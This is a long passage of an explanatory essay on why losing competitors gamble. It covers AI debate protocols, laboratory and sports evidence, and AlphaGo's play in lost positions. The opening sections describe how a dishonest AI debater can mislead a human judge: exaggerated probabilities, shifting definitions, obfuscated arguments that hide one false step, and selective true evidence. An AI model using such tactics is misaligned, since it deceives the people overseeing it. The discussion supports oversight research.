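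A win-or-lose objective also distorts statements of probability. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true. If one debater says 98% and the other says 99.99%, the second will look more accurate whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that training debaters to maximise their win probability leads to dishonesty, and they instead use the expected score from a rule that measures accuracy. A debater can gain from this exaggeration without being behind. The exaggerated estimate is usually slightly closer to the truth and occasionally much further from it, but the size of the error doesn't matter when only the verdict counts.

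Their later rules also deduct a small part of a debater's score when it chooses where the debate goes next. In a 2021 interview with Filan for the podcast AXRP, Barnes explains that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can accept the penalty, because it will regain the points when it gets there. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake. Without the penalty, it could steer the debate towards an irrelevant question and force a draw, which Barnes says worried the team as much as a dishonest win. But the penalty works only on a debater who cares about its score, and one who cares only about the verdict and expects to lose has no reason to save points.

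### Ambiguity and a challenge worth a coin flip

There are four prime numbers up to 10: 2, 3, 5 and 7. A dishonest debater defending the answer five can say there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent disputes the first claim, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the opponent disputes the second, it lists 5 and 7. Either list looks fine by itself, and the judge may not notice that the debater has counted 5 twice. Such ambiguity raises q, because the debater can decide what it meant after it sees which claim the opponent disputes.

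The OpenAI team's remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy has no information about which half of the argument is under attack. If it answers that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, the second claim is false, and if it answers that 5 counts both times, the two claims no longer add up to the total. If it answers at random, the questioner can ask several times and show the judge the contradictory answers.

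People can't be copied, so the researchers suggested a version for teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room before the debate begins. If a debater suspects the opponent of changing a definition to suit the argument, they can issue a challenge. The challenger's absent teammate then guesses which of two definitions comes from the opponent's absent teammate. If the guess is right, the challenging team wins the debate.

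A commenter on the proposal pointed out that blind guessing succeeds half the time. Even if a wrong guess meant losing the debate, a dishonest team should issue a challenge as soon as its chance of winning fell below 50%. A baseless challenge would raise a team's chance from 10% to 50%. An honest team that was behind would have the same reason to make one. Another commenter called this a fatal flaw and argued that a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of winning. The second commenter proposed yes-or-no questions, with the challenger winning if the two teammates disagreed, but saw that a challenger could then ask something so obscure that honest teammates would disagree too.

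The team had not tested the two-person version and expected problems with it. They also considered letting debaters replay the debate from the disputed definition, but this relies on good faith, since a debater who expects to lose could keep going back to stop the debate from ending.

### Arguments too long to check

Cross-examination does not help when neither debater knows where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano use the term *obfuscated argument* for a long argument that fails because of a few bad steps, where both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find those steps.

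A dishonest debater can defend a false claim F with a recipe from formal logic. The debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, but nobody knows which. The debater then splits each assertion in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and only one is false. An opponent who has to guess at every split will find the false one about 0.1% of the time.

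When a dishonest debater makes a long argument with a hidden mistake, the judge hears one debater say that the argument is probably sound and the other say that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge hears almost the same thing when a dishonest opponent attacks a long honest argument. Checking individual steps rarely helps the judge tell the two cases apart, because nearly every step of the flawed argument is also correct. A judge who rejected all long arguments would reject many true conclusions. If the judge can do no better than guess, the debater with the false answer wins half the time.

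*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why long arguments are hard to avoid. An AI system may reach its answer in a short computation, but a version of that computation that a person could judge may be far too long for the system to write out. Debaters are supposed to examine only a small part of that version, so they need to know which part.

The evidence that people can produce these arguments at will is thin. Barnes and Christiano believe it is possible for all the physics questions they studied, and they wrote out several examples. But in the interview with Filan, Barnes says that the team had not shown this robustly by experiment and had mostly judged the arguments by eye. She says an argument about mechanics might look suspicious to her, but she would have no such sense in quantum physics. An expert's suspicion also helps only if the expert can explain it to the judge.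 Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol mentioned earlier, is one attempt to avoid this problem.

### Misleading a judge with true statements

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, leave lies out of their main model because a lie cannot benefit a debater if the opponent can point it out and the judge can then check and penalise it. They in effect assume that q is zero, and look at what a debater can still do with true statements.

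In the model, the world is a long list of numbers, called features, and the question is about some function of them. Each debater gives an answer, and then the two take turns revealing the true values of N features each. The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how likely different worlds are and updates them correctly. A debater's payoff rises as its own answer gets closer to the judge's final estimate and as its opponent's gets farther away. Because payoffs are graded in this way, no debater in the model is desperate in the win-or-lose sense, but a desperate debater could use the same tactics.

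If the question depends on at most N features, the best strategy is to give the correct answer, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone. But if it depends on N + 1 features or more, the debate can end with a completely wrong answer.

In one example from Kovařík and Carey, the answer is yes only if ten separate facts all hold, and the judge thinks this unlikely. The debater who says yes has to establish all ten, while the opponent only has to talk about something else. In another, the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features equal one, and the judge expects nearly all of them to be zero. Each time a debater reveals another feature equal to one, the answer reverses and the judge feels sure that no more will follow, so the last speaker wins. In a third, a debater stalls by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The judge's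 estimate drops sharply and stays low until the opponent has spent one or more turns explaining the solution.

They observe that a debater can make much bolder claims when the opponent has no chance to reply. They suggest swapping the order of speaking as a test. If this changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. They also expect that losing debaters may complicate a debate to increase its variance, but they do not model this.

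Another of their results could help prevent desperate gambles. Suppose the arguments are independent pieces of evidence and each debater uses its strongest ones first. Then no argument can move the judge more than the same debater's previous one did. If the losing debater could not catch up even if all its remaining arguments were as strong as its last, the judge can stop the debate without changing the result. Stopping would also remove the turns in which that debater had nothing left to lose. But the calculation holds only if debaters cannot lie, because an invented argument can be stronger than any true one.

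### How a threshold rewards selective evidence

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calculates how much a prosecutor can gain from true evidence when the verdict depends on a threshold. A judge believes a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and she convicts if this probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses what to investigate, but the law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows which investigation he chose.

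Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 and also 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and clears the other 40. Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, so the judge puts the probability of guilt for each at exactly 0.5, which is enough for her to convict.

| Investigation | Judge's credence in guilt | Convictions | Average credence |
|---|---|---|---|
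| None | 0.3 in every case | 0% | 0.3 |
| One that reveals the truth | 1 in 30% of cases, 0 in 70% | 30% | 0.3 |
| The prosecutor's best | 0.5 in 60% of cases, 0 in 40% | 60% | 0.3 |

If a judge updates correctly, evidence cannot shift her credence in a predictable direction, so the average credence is the same in every row. If the prosecutor's payoff were the judge's credence, no investigation would be worth more to him than any other. He gains only because the verdict depends on a threshold. The evidence that clears 40 defendants does not hurt him, since the judge would have acquitted them anyway, and the evidence against the other 60 turns acquittals into convictions. If the judge instead starts above the threshold, at 0.6, she convicts by default, and the prosecutor does best to give her no further information.

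More variance does not always help the side that is behind. If the prosecutor reveals the truth, the variance of the judge's credence is 0.21, compared with 0.06 under his best investigation, but he wins half as often. He does best when her credence reaches the threshold as often as possible and never exceeds it.

Stricter judges reduce the gain without removing it. A judge who convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9 will still convict a third of the defendants, compared with 30% if the judge knew the truth. In a model by Robertson, the prosecutor gains even when the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, provided the prosecutor does not underestimate this aversion. A debate judge who has to choose between two sides has less room to be strict, because a higher bar for one debater means a lower bar for the other.

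The prosecutor's task is easier than a debater's because he has no opponent. The model also requires a judge who can list the possible states of the world and assign a probability to each. A contributor to *Bayesian persuasion*, a forum discussion that applies the model to AI, expects this to be practically impossible in most cases.

### Can the judge discount late claims?

If losing debaters tend to gamble, a judge who knows this should be suspicious of their surprising late claims, which would lower q. This argument has some merit, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the prosecutor's gain is an upper limit for persuaders who cannot bind themselves to report honestly. So no strategy, including lying, can win more than 60% of cases against a judge who starts at 0.3 and updates correctly.

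However, suspicion also hurts losing debaters who are telling the truth. Suppose that 30% of losing debaters have a true point that ought to reverse the verdict, and that the other 70% bluff because they have nothing to lose. If the judge cannot tell the difference, she should reject all of these claims, since most are false. This defeats the bluffs, but it also leaves the wrong verdict in place whenever the point was true.

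The judge can do better if the opponent has a chance to reply. Suppose opponents refute 80% of the false claims and none of the true ones. Of 100 late claims, the 30 true ones survive, as do 14 of the 70 false ones. About 68% of the surviving claims are true, so the judge should accept them. A lie then passes 20% of the time, so any debater with p below 20% gains by telling one, even though the judge has correctly allowed for bluffing. She should reject surviving claims only if opponents refute fewer than four in seven of the false ones.

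The opponent's right to reply therefore matters more than the judge's suspicion. Nobody can refute a new claim made in the final turn, so the judge should usually ignore it unless she can check it herself. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that adding more critics does not always help. If the parties lose something by concealing or falsifying information, each may reveal more when the others do. If they instead lose something by disclosing verifiable information, each may reveal less when the others reveal more, and the decision-maker can end up worse off with more parties.

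The judge also has to estimate how often debaters in a given position are bluffing. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes a similar difficulty, in which a firm reads a central bank's announcement without knowing whether it is the official report or a message a political leader chose. A judge who overestimates bluffing will reject too many true claims, and one who underestimates it will accept too many lies. Real judges will make both mistakes, so the calculation above, with its 20% success rate for lies, is probably a favourable case.

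### Honest debaters who are behind

A debater with the right answer can also be losing, because the judge may start with a common misconception, or the truth may take ten facts to establish while the opponent needs none. If such a debater has a 10% chance of winning, it gains from a lie that goes undetected 15% of the time, just as its opponent would in the same position. The OpenAI experiments excluded this possibility by asking one person to be honest throughout, but a model that learns only from verdicts has no such instruction.

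Catching a debater in a lie is therefore imperfect evidence that their answer is wrong. Suppose the debater with the wrong answer is behind in 80% of debates, the one with the right answer is behind in the rest, and debaters who are behind lie equally often whichever answer they have. One in five exposed lies then comes from the debater with the right answer. On questions where first impressions are usually wrong, that debater could tell most of the lies, and a rule that anyone caught lying loses would often produce the wrong verdict.

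The same incentive can lead a debater to make a true point that looks unlikely. Suppose a debater has a subtle but correct argument that it expects the judge to accept only 25% of the time, and it will lose if the judge rejects it. The debater should leave the argument out if it would otherwise have a 60% chance of winning, but use it if that chance is only 10%. In the second case, the judge may learn something important, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped.

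A losing debater will choose the true point or a lie, whichever is more likely to succeed. The true point is a better choice than a lie that succeeds 20% of the time, but a worse one than a lie that succeeds 40% of the time. A true point can fail if the judge does not follow it, but a lie also has to survive an opponent looking for a refutation. The better opponents are at finding refutations, the more reason a losing debater has to make a true point, if one is available.

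## Evidence from people: laboratory contests and records of real ones

The theory predicts that people who are behind in a contest will take more risk than those who are ahead. Economists have looked for this pattern in experiments with students and finance professionals, and in records of sport and investment. They often find it, but differences in ability or temperament between those behind and those ahead could also explain it. Experimenters can rule out this explanation by assigning leads at random, whereas players in a real league or market mostly earn their positions.

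### Leaders, followers and shared luck

Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, studied a contest in which two people choose at the same time between a safe and a risky strategy, and one of them may have a lead. If both choose the risky strategy, their results can be independent, identical or anything in between. They worked out that the best choices depend on the size of the lead and on how closely the risky results are related, and then ran the contest in a laboratory.

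The leader's best choice depends partly on whether the players share the same luck. Suppose the safe strategy adds nothing to a player's score, the risky one adds a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and the leader is 10 points ahead. If only the follower gambles, the follower wins 16% of the time. If both gamble and their luck is independent, the gap varies more and the follower wins 24% of the time, so the leader should play safe.

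If both gamble on the same luck, the gap stays at 10 and the follower cannot win. The leader therefore wants to copy the follower, while the follower wants to do the opposite of the leader, as with Cabral's two laboratories. In equilibrium, each gambles half the time and the follower wins 8% of the time. If their luck is only partly correlated, the leader's best reply to a gambling follower is to gamble too when the correlation is above one half, because this makes the gap less variable. Below one half, joining the gamble makes the gap more variable. A leader who takes risks is therefore not necessarily being reckless.

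Nieken and Sliwka report that their subjects mostly behaved as the model predicts. People can evidently adjust their risk to the structure of a contest, at least when they have only two options and know the rules exactly.

### Gambling over several rounds

In *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012) let leads develop during play. They put 120 Norwegian students into groups of three for nine rounds. In each round a student received 100 units of experimental money and could bet any part of it. A bet won two and a half times the stake with probability one third and lost the stake otherwise. Everyone received a participation fee of 50 kroner, but only the student with the most money in each group after nine rounds received the prize of 600 kroner.

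Half of the students placed a new bet every round and saw their opponents' results each time. In this group, students who were behind bet 68.2 units on average and leaders bet 47.2, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

Some of this difference may arise because cautious students are more likely to get ahead. Two out of three bets lose, so a student can often lead by not betting. If one student bets nothing in the first round and the other two bet everything, the cautious one is ahead afterwards with probability 4/9, compared with 5/18 for each of the others. Eriksen and Kvaløy therefore also compared students of the same sex who had placed the same bet in the previous round. Leaders still bet about 41 units less, in an estimate that accounts for bets being limited to between 0 and 100.

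The other 60 students fixed their bets for three rounds at a time. In the last three rounds, those who were behind bet 77.2 units and leaders bet 54.8 (p = 0.018). In the middle three rounds, leaders bet more (61.9 against 45.1), but the difference was not significant. The timing fits the theory, in which gambling helps mainly near the end, but the middle rounds are too noisy to be strong evidence.

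In the last round, a follower whose leader bets nothing has to bet more than 0.4 units for every unit of deficit to have any chance of overtaking, so a follower who is 80 units behind has to bet more than 32. Among students who bet every round, bets rose by only 0.035 units for each unit of deficit. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a follower who always bets 100 can make up any deficit below 250.

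Leaders should sometimes take risks too. Suppose a student leads a single opponent by 80 units in the last round and expects the opponent to bet everything. If the leader bets nothing, the chance of winning is 67%. Betting 70 raises it to 78%, because the leader still wins if both bets fail and now also wins if both succeed.

The experiment also cannot show whether followers would have given up expected money for more variance. The lottery earns an average profit of a sixth of the stake, so betting more raised their expected earnings. The results also do not rule out a wish to break even after losses, because Eriksen and Kvaløy do not report whether leaders bet more after losing a bet.

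The experimenters did vary the payoff. Another 160 students played the same lottery but kept whatever they earned. The contest raised the average bet from 49.2 to 59.9 among students who bet every round, but lowered it from 59.1 to 54.7 among those who bet for three rounds at a time. Because the experimenters controlled both the payoff and the frequency of feedback, these differences are better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison between leaders and followers.

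Eriksen and Kvaløy calculated that players who think only about the next result should bet less when they choose every round, but in the contest they bet more. One explanation they offer is that people dislike trailing for its own sake. A three-round bet can leave students far behind before they can respond, so those who dislike trailing would avoid large bets early on. If so, the final prize doesn't explain all of the students' gambling.

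### Gambles that could only hurt

In a later experiment, reported in *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) removed any strategic reason to gamble. The 192 students played 15 separate rounds in groups of two or four. Everyone started each round with 100 units and could bet on a lottery with a 20% chance of winning. The student with the most units at the end of the round won a cash prize, with ties broken at random.

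The best bet is always zero. If all four students in a group bet nothing, each wins a quarter of the time. A student who bets when the other three don't wins only a fifth of the time. If the other three all bet, a student who bets nothing wins whenever all three lose, which happens 51% of the time. The students' attitudes to risk don't change the best bet, because only the winner receives anything.

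Most students bet anyway.

| Contest | Lottery pays | Feedback about the winner | Average bet | Share of bets at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 4 times the bet | No | 17.8 | 63% |
| Four players | 4 times the bet | No | 36.7 | 28% |
| Four players | 4 times the bet | Yes | 50.5 | 20% |
| Four players | 10 times the bet | Yes | 52.1 | 18% |

In the rows where the lottery pays four times the bet, students who bet were giving up a chance of the prize and, on average, a fifth of the units they staked. Raising the payment to ten times the bet made betting profitable on average but hardly changed what students did, so they were probably not confusing the units with the prize.

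Students bet more when they were told how many units the last winner had. A winner with a high total had gambled successfully, and the others tended to bet more in the next round, even though a successful gamble isn't necessarily a wise one. Eriksen and Kvaløy suggest that people associate success with risk because bold winners are easy to remember.

This experiment shows that a contest can encourage players to take gambles that lower their own chance of winning. Risky play by losing competitors is therefore weak evidence that they have calculated their odds. No player started a round behind, so the experiment does not measure how being behind affects risk-taking.

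Finance professionals who are behind may take more risk even without a prize. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, tested 657 professionals and 432 students. Underperforming professionals took more risk both when they competed for a prize and when they were only ranked. Students responded only to the prize. In an earlier version with the same title and 204 professionals (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2016), the rankings were anonymous, and tying money to rank did not increase risk-taking further.

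Reputation seems to explain little of this. In *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions*, Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues (2019) ran experiments with 864 students and 330 professionals, and sometimes publicly announced the winners or losers. Underperforming professionals took more risk even when nothing was announced. The remaining explanation is that they wanted to see themselves as good at their job, a motive that changing how they were paid would not remove.

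### An experiment framed as an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked pairs of people recruited online to play companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

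Unsafe also paid more in the short run. If the opponent chose Safe, a player earned 1 unit for choosing Safe and 2.4 for choosing Unsafe. If the opponent chose Unsafe, the player earned 0.6 units for Safe and 2 for Unsafe. The player who had taken more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback from Unsafe development, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment.

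Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. The first was that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. From the second round on, the average share of Unsafe choices was 56.4% at the higher risk and 55.8% at the lower. The second was that people's appetite for risk, measured before the race by a separate choice between gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe.

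The researchers added the 10% version after seeing that participants were not behaving as the original model predicted. Unsafe choices were more common in that version, at 64.0%. But the researchers ran the versions at different times and with different groups. South Africans made up 69% of the participants in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version. Once the analysis allowed for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between versions were not significant.

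The result in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 participants in 172 pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han estimated how the odds of choosing Unsafe depended on both players' previous choices and on the distance between the players. They fitted two full versions of this model, one of which also accounted for each participant's first choice.

In that version, players chose Unsafe more often the further behind they were, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe (p = 0.048). In the version that left out the first choice, the estimate had the same sign but was not significant (p = 0.113). The preregistered type of analysis gave p = 0.064.

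The estimate also applies to only one of four situations. Combining the coefficients in the first version gives the effect of being one step further behind in each situation.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | +34% |
| Only the opponent chose Unsafe | +8% |
| Only the participant chose Unsafe | −16% |
| Both chose Unsafe | −19% |

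A 34% increase in the odds would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 57%. But participants who had just chosen Unsafe seem, if anything, to have played more safely as they fell behind. In a simpler analysis, which estimated one effect of position across all situations and did not adjust for the first choice, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play, though this evidence was also weak (p < 0.1).

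These estimates are hard to interpret because progress in this race involves no luck. Everyone gains 1 step per round plus half a step for each Unsafe choice, so a player who is one step behind has chosen Unsafe two fewer times than the opponent. Cautious people therefore fall behind, and then tend to keep choosing Safe. This could hide a real effect of falling behind, and adjusting for past choices differently could change the estimates.

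The opponent's last choice was a much better predictor. In both full models, people were significantly more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. If the players were level and the participant had last chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds that the participant would choose Unsafe by roughly 80 to 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han also reproduced the differences between versions with a model in which players always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or copy the opponent's last move, none of which depends directly on who is ahead.

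Unsafe always moved a player further forward than Safe, so it was not a gamble on the outcome of the race either. A player who was sure to lose had a different reason to choose it. Unsafe paid 1.4 units more per round whatever the opponent did, and a loser could not suffer a setback. Each additional Unsafe choice increased a leader's risk of losing the prize.

Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90% and the opponent always chooses Safe. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the race with a 10% risk of a setback, and expects about 99 units. A player who chooses Unsafe every time also wins, but expects only about 12. So a leader has a good reason to stop taking risks and a hopeless follower doesn't, even though neither benefits from variance. The experiment is a fair test of whether people cut corners when they have nothing to lose, but it provides only weak evidence that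 they do.

### Speed and mistakes in biathlon

Biathletes ski several laps and stop between them to shoot at targets. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) examines two biathlon disciplines in which all the athletes are on the course together and the first to finish wins. Missing a target loses an athlete time. Skiing hard just before shooting gains a few seconds but leaves the athlete out of breath, and in the records, faster skiing at that point goes with more misses.

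Gürtler and colleagues first modelled this choice. An athlete's performance is their starting position, plus their speed, minus their loss from mistakes. This loss follows an exponential distribution, which has many small values and a few large ones. Each extra unit of speed raises the average loss by exactly one unit, so going faster leaves average performance unchanged. But the standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so the spread of results also grows by one unit, which makes an increase in speed a mean-preserving spread.

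Suppose two athletes each lose one unit to mistakes on average, and one starts a unit behind. The follower wins 18% of the time. Going one unit faster closes the gap but raises the follower's average loss from mistakes to two units. The follower then wins whenever the leader loses more to mistakes, which happens a third of the time.

In the full model, going faster than one's natural pace also takes effort. Gürtler and colleagues show that followers always go faster than their natural pace in equilibrium, while leaders may or may not. Their main result is that athletes take more risk when they have more rivals and when those rivals are closer to them.

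Race records show the same pattern. Biathletes skied faster on the last stretch before the final shooting when more competitors were within a few seconds of them, ahead or behind, and when the gaps to the nearest ones were small. This held after the researchers accounted for each athlete's current rank. They also surveyed biathletes about their attitude to risk. Those who liked risk took more of it in races, but accounting for this did not change the main result.

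The survey helps to rule out one rival explanation, that bolder athletes end up in crowded parts of the race, but others remain. An athlete with company may ski faster because racing side by side is motivating, or because skiing behind someone reduces air resistance, and neither is a decision to accept more variance. The records show only how fast the athletes skied and how well they shot, so the researchers have to infer the reason.

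Having close rivals is also different from being behind. An athlete who leads by two seconds has close rivals, while one who trails by two minutes may have none. The trailing athlete is unlikely to change the result by skiing a little faster before one round of shooting, and so has little reason to risk a miss. The incentive to gamble therefore depends on whether the gamble could close the gap.

Gürtler and colleagues cite several studies in which trailing athletes turned to riskier strategies, including work by Genakos and Pagliero and by Grund and co-authors. But in Genakos and Pagliero's records of weightlifting, risk does not simply rise as rank falls. Lifters announce the weight they will attempt, so the records show how ambitious they were as well as whether they succeeded. A lifter just outside the medals can reach one with a slightly heavier attempt, while one far down the ranking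 might need to lift more than they could manage. The relationship between rank and risk may vary between sports because trailing athletes differ in whether a riskier attempt could still win them a prize.

### Cheating from behind

Gürtler and colleagues intend their model to cover more than sport. One of their examples is a young researcher without a permanent job, whose experiment supports a new hypothesis but narrowly misses statistical significance. The researcher drops some inconvenient participants, calling them outliers, and publishes the result in a good journal. This improves the researcher's prospects immediately but risks a much larger loss later.

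They also cite a survey in which about one in twelve PhD students said they would publish fraudulent results if it helped them get ahead. This kind of survey cannot show whether students who are behind are more willing to cheat than others, and students who would cheat may not admit it.

The biathlon results do not show whether being behind causes people to cheat, either. Skiing fast before a round of shooting is within the rules, and missing a target is no disgrace. Many people who would take that risk would refuse to falsify data at the same odds. To show that being behind causes cheating, an experimenter would have to assign the positions and give everyone the same opportunity to misreport.

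We might also expect the most cheating from people just short of a goal, rather than those furthest behind, because they need only a small lie, which is hard to detect. Suppose a small lie raises one such person's chance of success from 10% to 60%, while the large lie that someone far behind needs raises theirs from 1% to 5%. If they care only about success, both gain from lying, but the first gains 50 percentage points and the second only 4. If both also risk punishment or would feel guilty, the second may well decide not to lie.

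Evidence that people cheat when they narrowly miss a target would not show that people in hopeless positions cheat more. Those with the worst prospects have the least to lose, but they may also have no lie that anyone would believe. The two patterns should therefore be measured separately.

### When risk has a visible price

In most of these studies, taking more risk did not mean a worse average result. The students' nine-round lottery was profitable, the Unsafe option was faster, and speed in the biathlon model leaves average performance unchanged. In ice hockey, a late gamble clearly worsens the average result. A team that is a goal behind near the end can replace its goalkeeper with another attacker, which makes it more likely to score but much more likely to concede into an empty net.

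Suppose that with both goalkeepers on the ice, each team scores 0.04 goals a minute. If the trailing team takes its goalkeeper off, it scores 0.12 and concedes 0.25, so its expected goal difference falls by 0.13 a minute. Suppose also that an equaliser gives the team an even chance of winning and that conceding another goal means it loses.

Let V be the trailing team's current chance of winning. Removing the goalkeeper adds 0.08 goals a minute for the team, each of which raises its chance from V to one half. It also adds 0.21 goals a minute for the opponent, each of which reduces the chance from V to zero. The gamble therefore helps when

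0.08 × (0.5 − V) > 0.21 × V,

or when V is below about 13.8%. As time runs out, V falls, and it reaches this level with about five minutes left. A coach who removes the goalkeeper then wins about 14% of such games. One who waits until the last minute wins about 11%.

These scoring rates are invented, and the best time to remove the goalkeeper depends on the real ones. But calculating that time allows a stricter test than asking whether trailing teams take more risk than leading ones. Coaches who removed the goalkeeper only in the last minute would pass the simpler test, since they gamble when behind and never when ahead, but they would still miss chances to win by waiting too long. They might wait because they fear more blame for a heavy defeat than for a narrow one, which would mean they care about the margin as well as the result.

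In Skinner's basketball example, a weaker team that switches to three-point shots when it is only 3 points behind, with 20 possessions left, takes more risk because it is losing, but also reduces its chance of winning. Researchers who counted only trailing teams' three-point attempts could not tell panic from good strategy. Defenders also affect the count, because a team that is ahead may guard the three-point line and leave easier shots open.

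### Funds that are having a bad year

Investors tend to move their money into the funds that did best relative to others, and Gürtler and colleagues explain that inflows rise more and more steeply with relative performance. A manager who is behind can therefore gain more from a strong second half of the year than they would lose from a weak one. This rewards risk in a similar way to a win-or-lose objective, although it isn't one.

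Whether managers respond is less clear. Eriksen and Kvaløy describe the evidence as mixed, citing Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) and Busse (2001) among others. Researchers have to estimate a fund's risk from its returns, which makes changes in risk difficult to measure. Six monthly returns give an estimate of the standard deviation that is typically wrong by about 30%, even if each month is independent of the last. With 125 daily returns the error falls to about 6%, although prices on neighbouring days are often related, which can also distort the estimate. If a manager raised the fund's risk by a tenth in July, researchers could hardly detect it from monthly returns.

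A fund's returns can also become more variable because markets do, even if the manager changes nothing. A manager who is behind may also have less skill, or may hold unusual investments that did badly in spring and remain volatile in autumn. Records of what the manager bought and sold would help identify a deliberate gamble.

Experiments avoid these problems because the researcher sees every choice. Kirchler and colleagues found more risk-taking among underperforming professionals, which makes it plausible that some fund managers do the same. But a professional in an experiment can change an investment in seconds, while a fund manager has clients, a stated strategy and an employer who may object.

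### A league that draws lots

In some football competitions, two teams play each other twice, and a random draw decides which team has an advantage, such as playing at home, in the first match. That team is more likely to be ahead after the first match, for a reason unrelated to its ability. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2013), in *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments*, used this to separate the effect of leading from the effect of being the better team.

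One study considered two ways the result of the first match in a contest might affect the second. The leader might try harder because it is closer to winning the contest, and the team that is behind might take more risk because it has nothing to lose. The study found no evidence of the first effect and only a negligible amount of the second.

This conflicts with the large difference between leaders and followers in Eriksen and Kvaløy's experiment, perhaps partly because a draw changes a team's position only some of the time. Suppose the team with the early advantage leads after the first match in 50% of cases and trails in 25%, and that gambling raises a trailing team's chance of winning the contest by 5 percentage points. The net effect of gambling by both sides is then to lower the advantaged team's chance of winning by only 1.25 points. Researchers would need records of roughly 6,400 contests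 for that difference to equal two standard errors. A test based on final results could therefore miss a moderate effect.

The available choices may also be part of the reason. A student can double a bet by typing a different number, but a football team that wants more variance has to send defenders forward or change its players, and its opponent can respond. The theory also gives the team little reason to sacrifice average performance with 90 minutes left. Most of the gambling should come in the last minutes of the second match, so comparing whole matches would dilute the effect.

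## Game-playing programs in losing positions

When a game-playing program plays wildly while behind, either the wild moves raise its chance of winning or the program plays badly in lost positions. A taste for risk is not the cause, because the program has no pride to protect or losses to win back. Its designers also know exactly what objective they gave it. They can change that objective and play the game again, which is not possible with a football team.

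### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo won the first three games of a five-game match against Lee Sedol. It held a strong position for the first half of the fourth game, according to *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a match log by DeepMind's chief executive. Lee, playing White, then found a brilliant move 78, and AlphaGo answered with a mistake.

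AlphaGo's value network, which estimates the probability of winning, did not lower its estimate immediately after the mistake. Hassabis said the estimate was around 70% at move 79 and "dived on move 87" (NPR, 2016). AlphaGo never recovered and resigned after 180 moves.

AlphaGo's own estimate still put it well ahead at move 79, so that move was not a desperate gamble. The moves that looked desperate came later. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf, who develops the Go program SmartGo, singles out moves 87 and 161, both threats that Lee could easily refute. Kierulf says such moves either lose points or use up opportunities the player might need later.

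They were arguably rational, because if quiet play was certain to lose, any threat that Lee might overlook gave a better chance of winning.

But Lee was very unlikely to overlook these threats, since AlphaGo itself could find the correct answer to each, as Kierulf points out. A threat that cannot succeed and uses up later opportunities lowers the chance of winning.

Kierulf's account is the more convincing of the two, but it rests on a single game. Move 87 is also an awkward example, because the estimate collapsed on that same move, and it is unclear from Hassabis's remark whether AlphaGo chose it before or after the estimate fell. Move 161 is a clearer example. Moves that look bad to experts are also not always bad. In the fifth game, which AlphaGo won, it made an early move that looked like a mistake, but Hassabis allows that the move may have been creative and effective.

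### How a search can favour an empty threat

AlphaGo and its successors choose moves with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations by exploring one line at a time. Each exploration, called a playout, starts from the current position, follows moves already in the tree, then adds and evaluates a new position. The program then includes that evaluation in the average for every position along the line.

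At each step, the search has to decide which move to explore next. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for KataGo, the program whose developer's example of moves X and Y opened the first section. The search picks the move with the highest value of

V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here V is the average evaluation of the positions explored after that move, P is the probability the neural network assigned to the move beforehand, n is the number of playouts that have tried it, and N is the total number of playouts for all available moves. The second term favours moves the search has rarely tried. Without it, the search would never return to a good move that it had first rated poorly.

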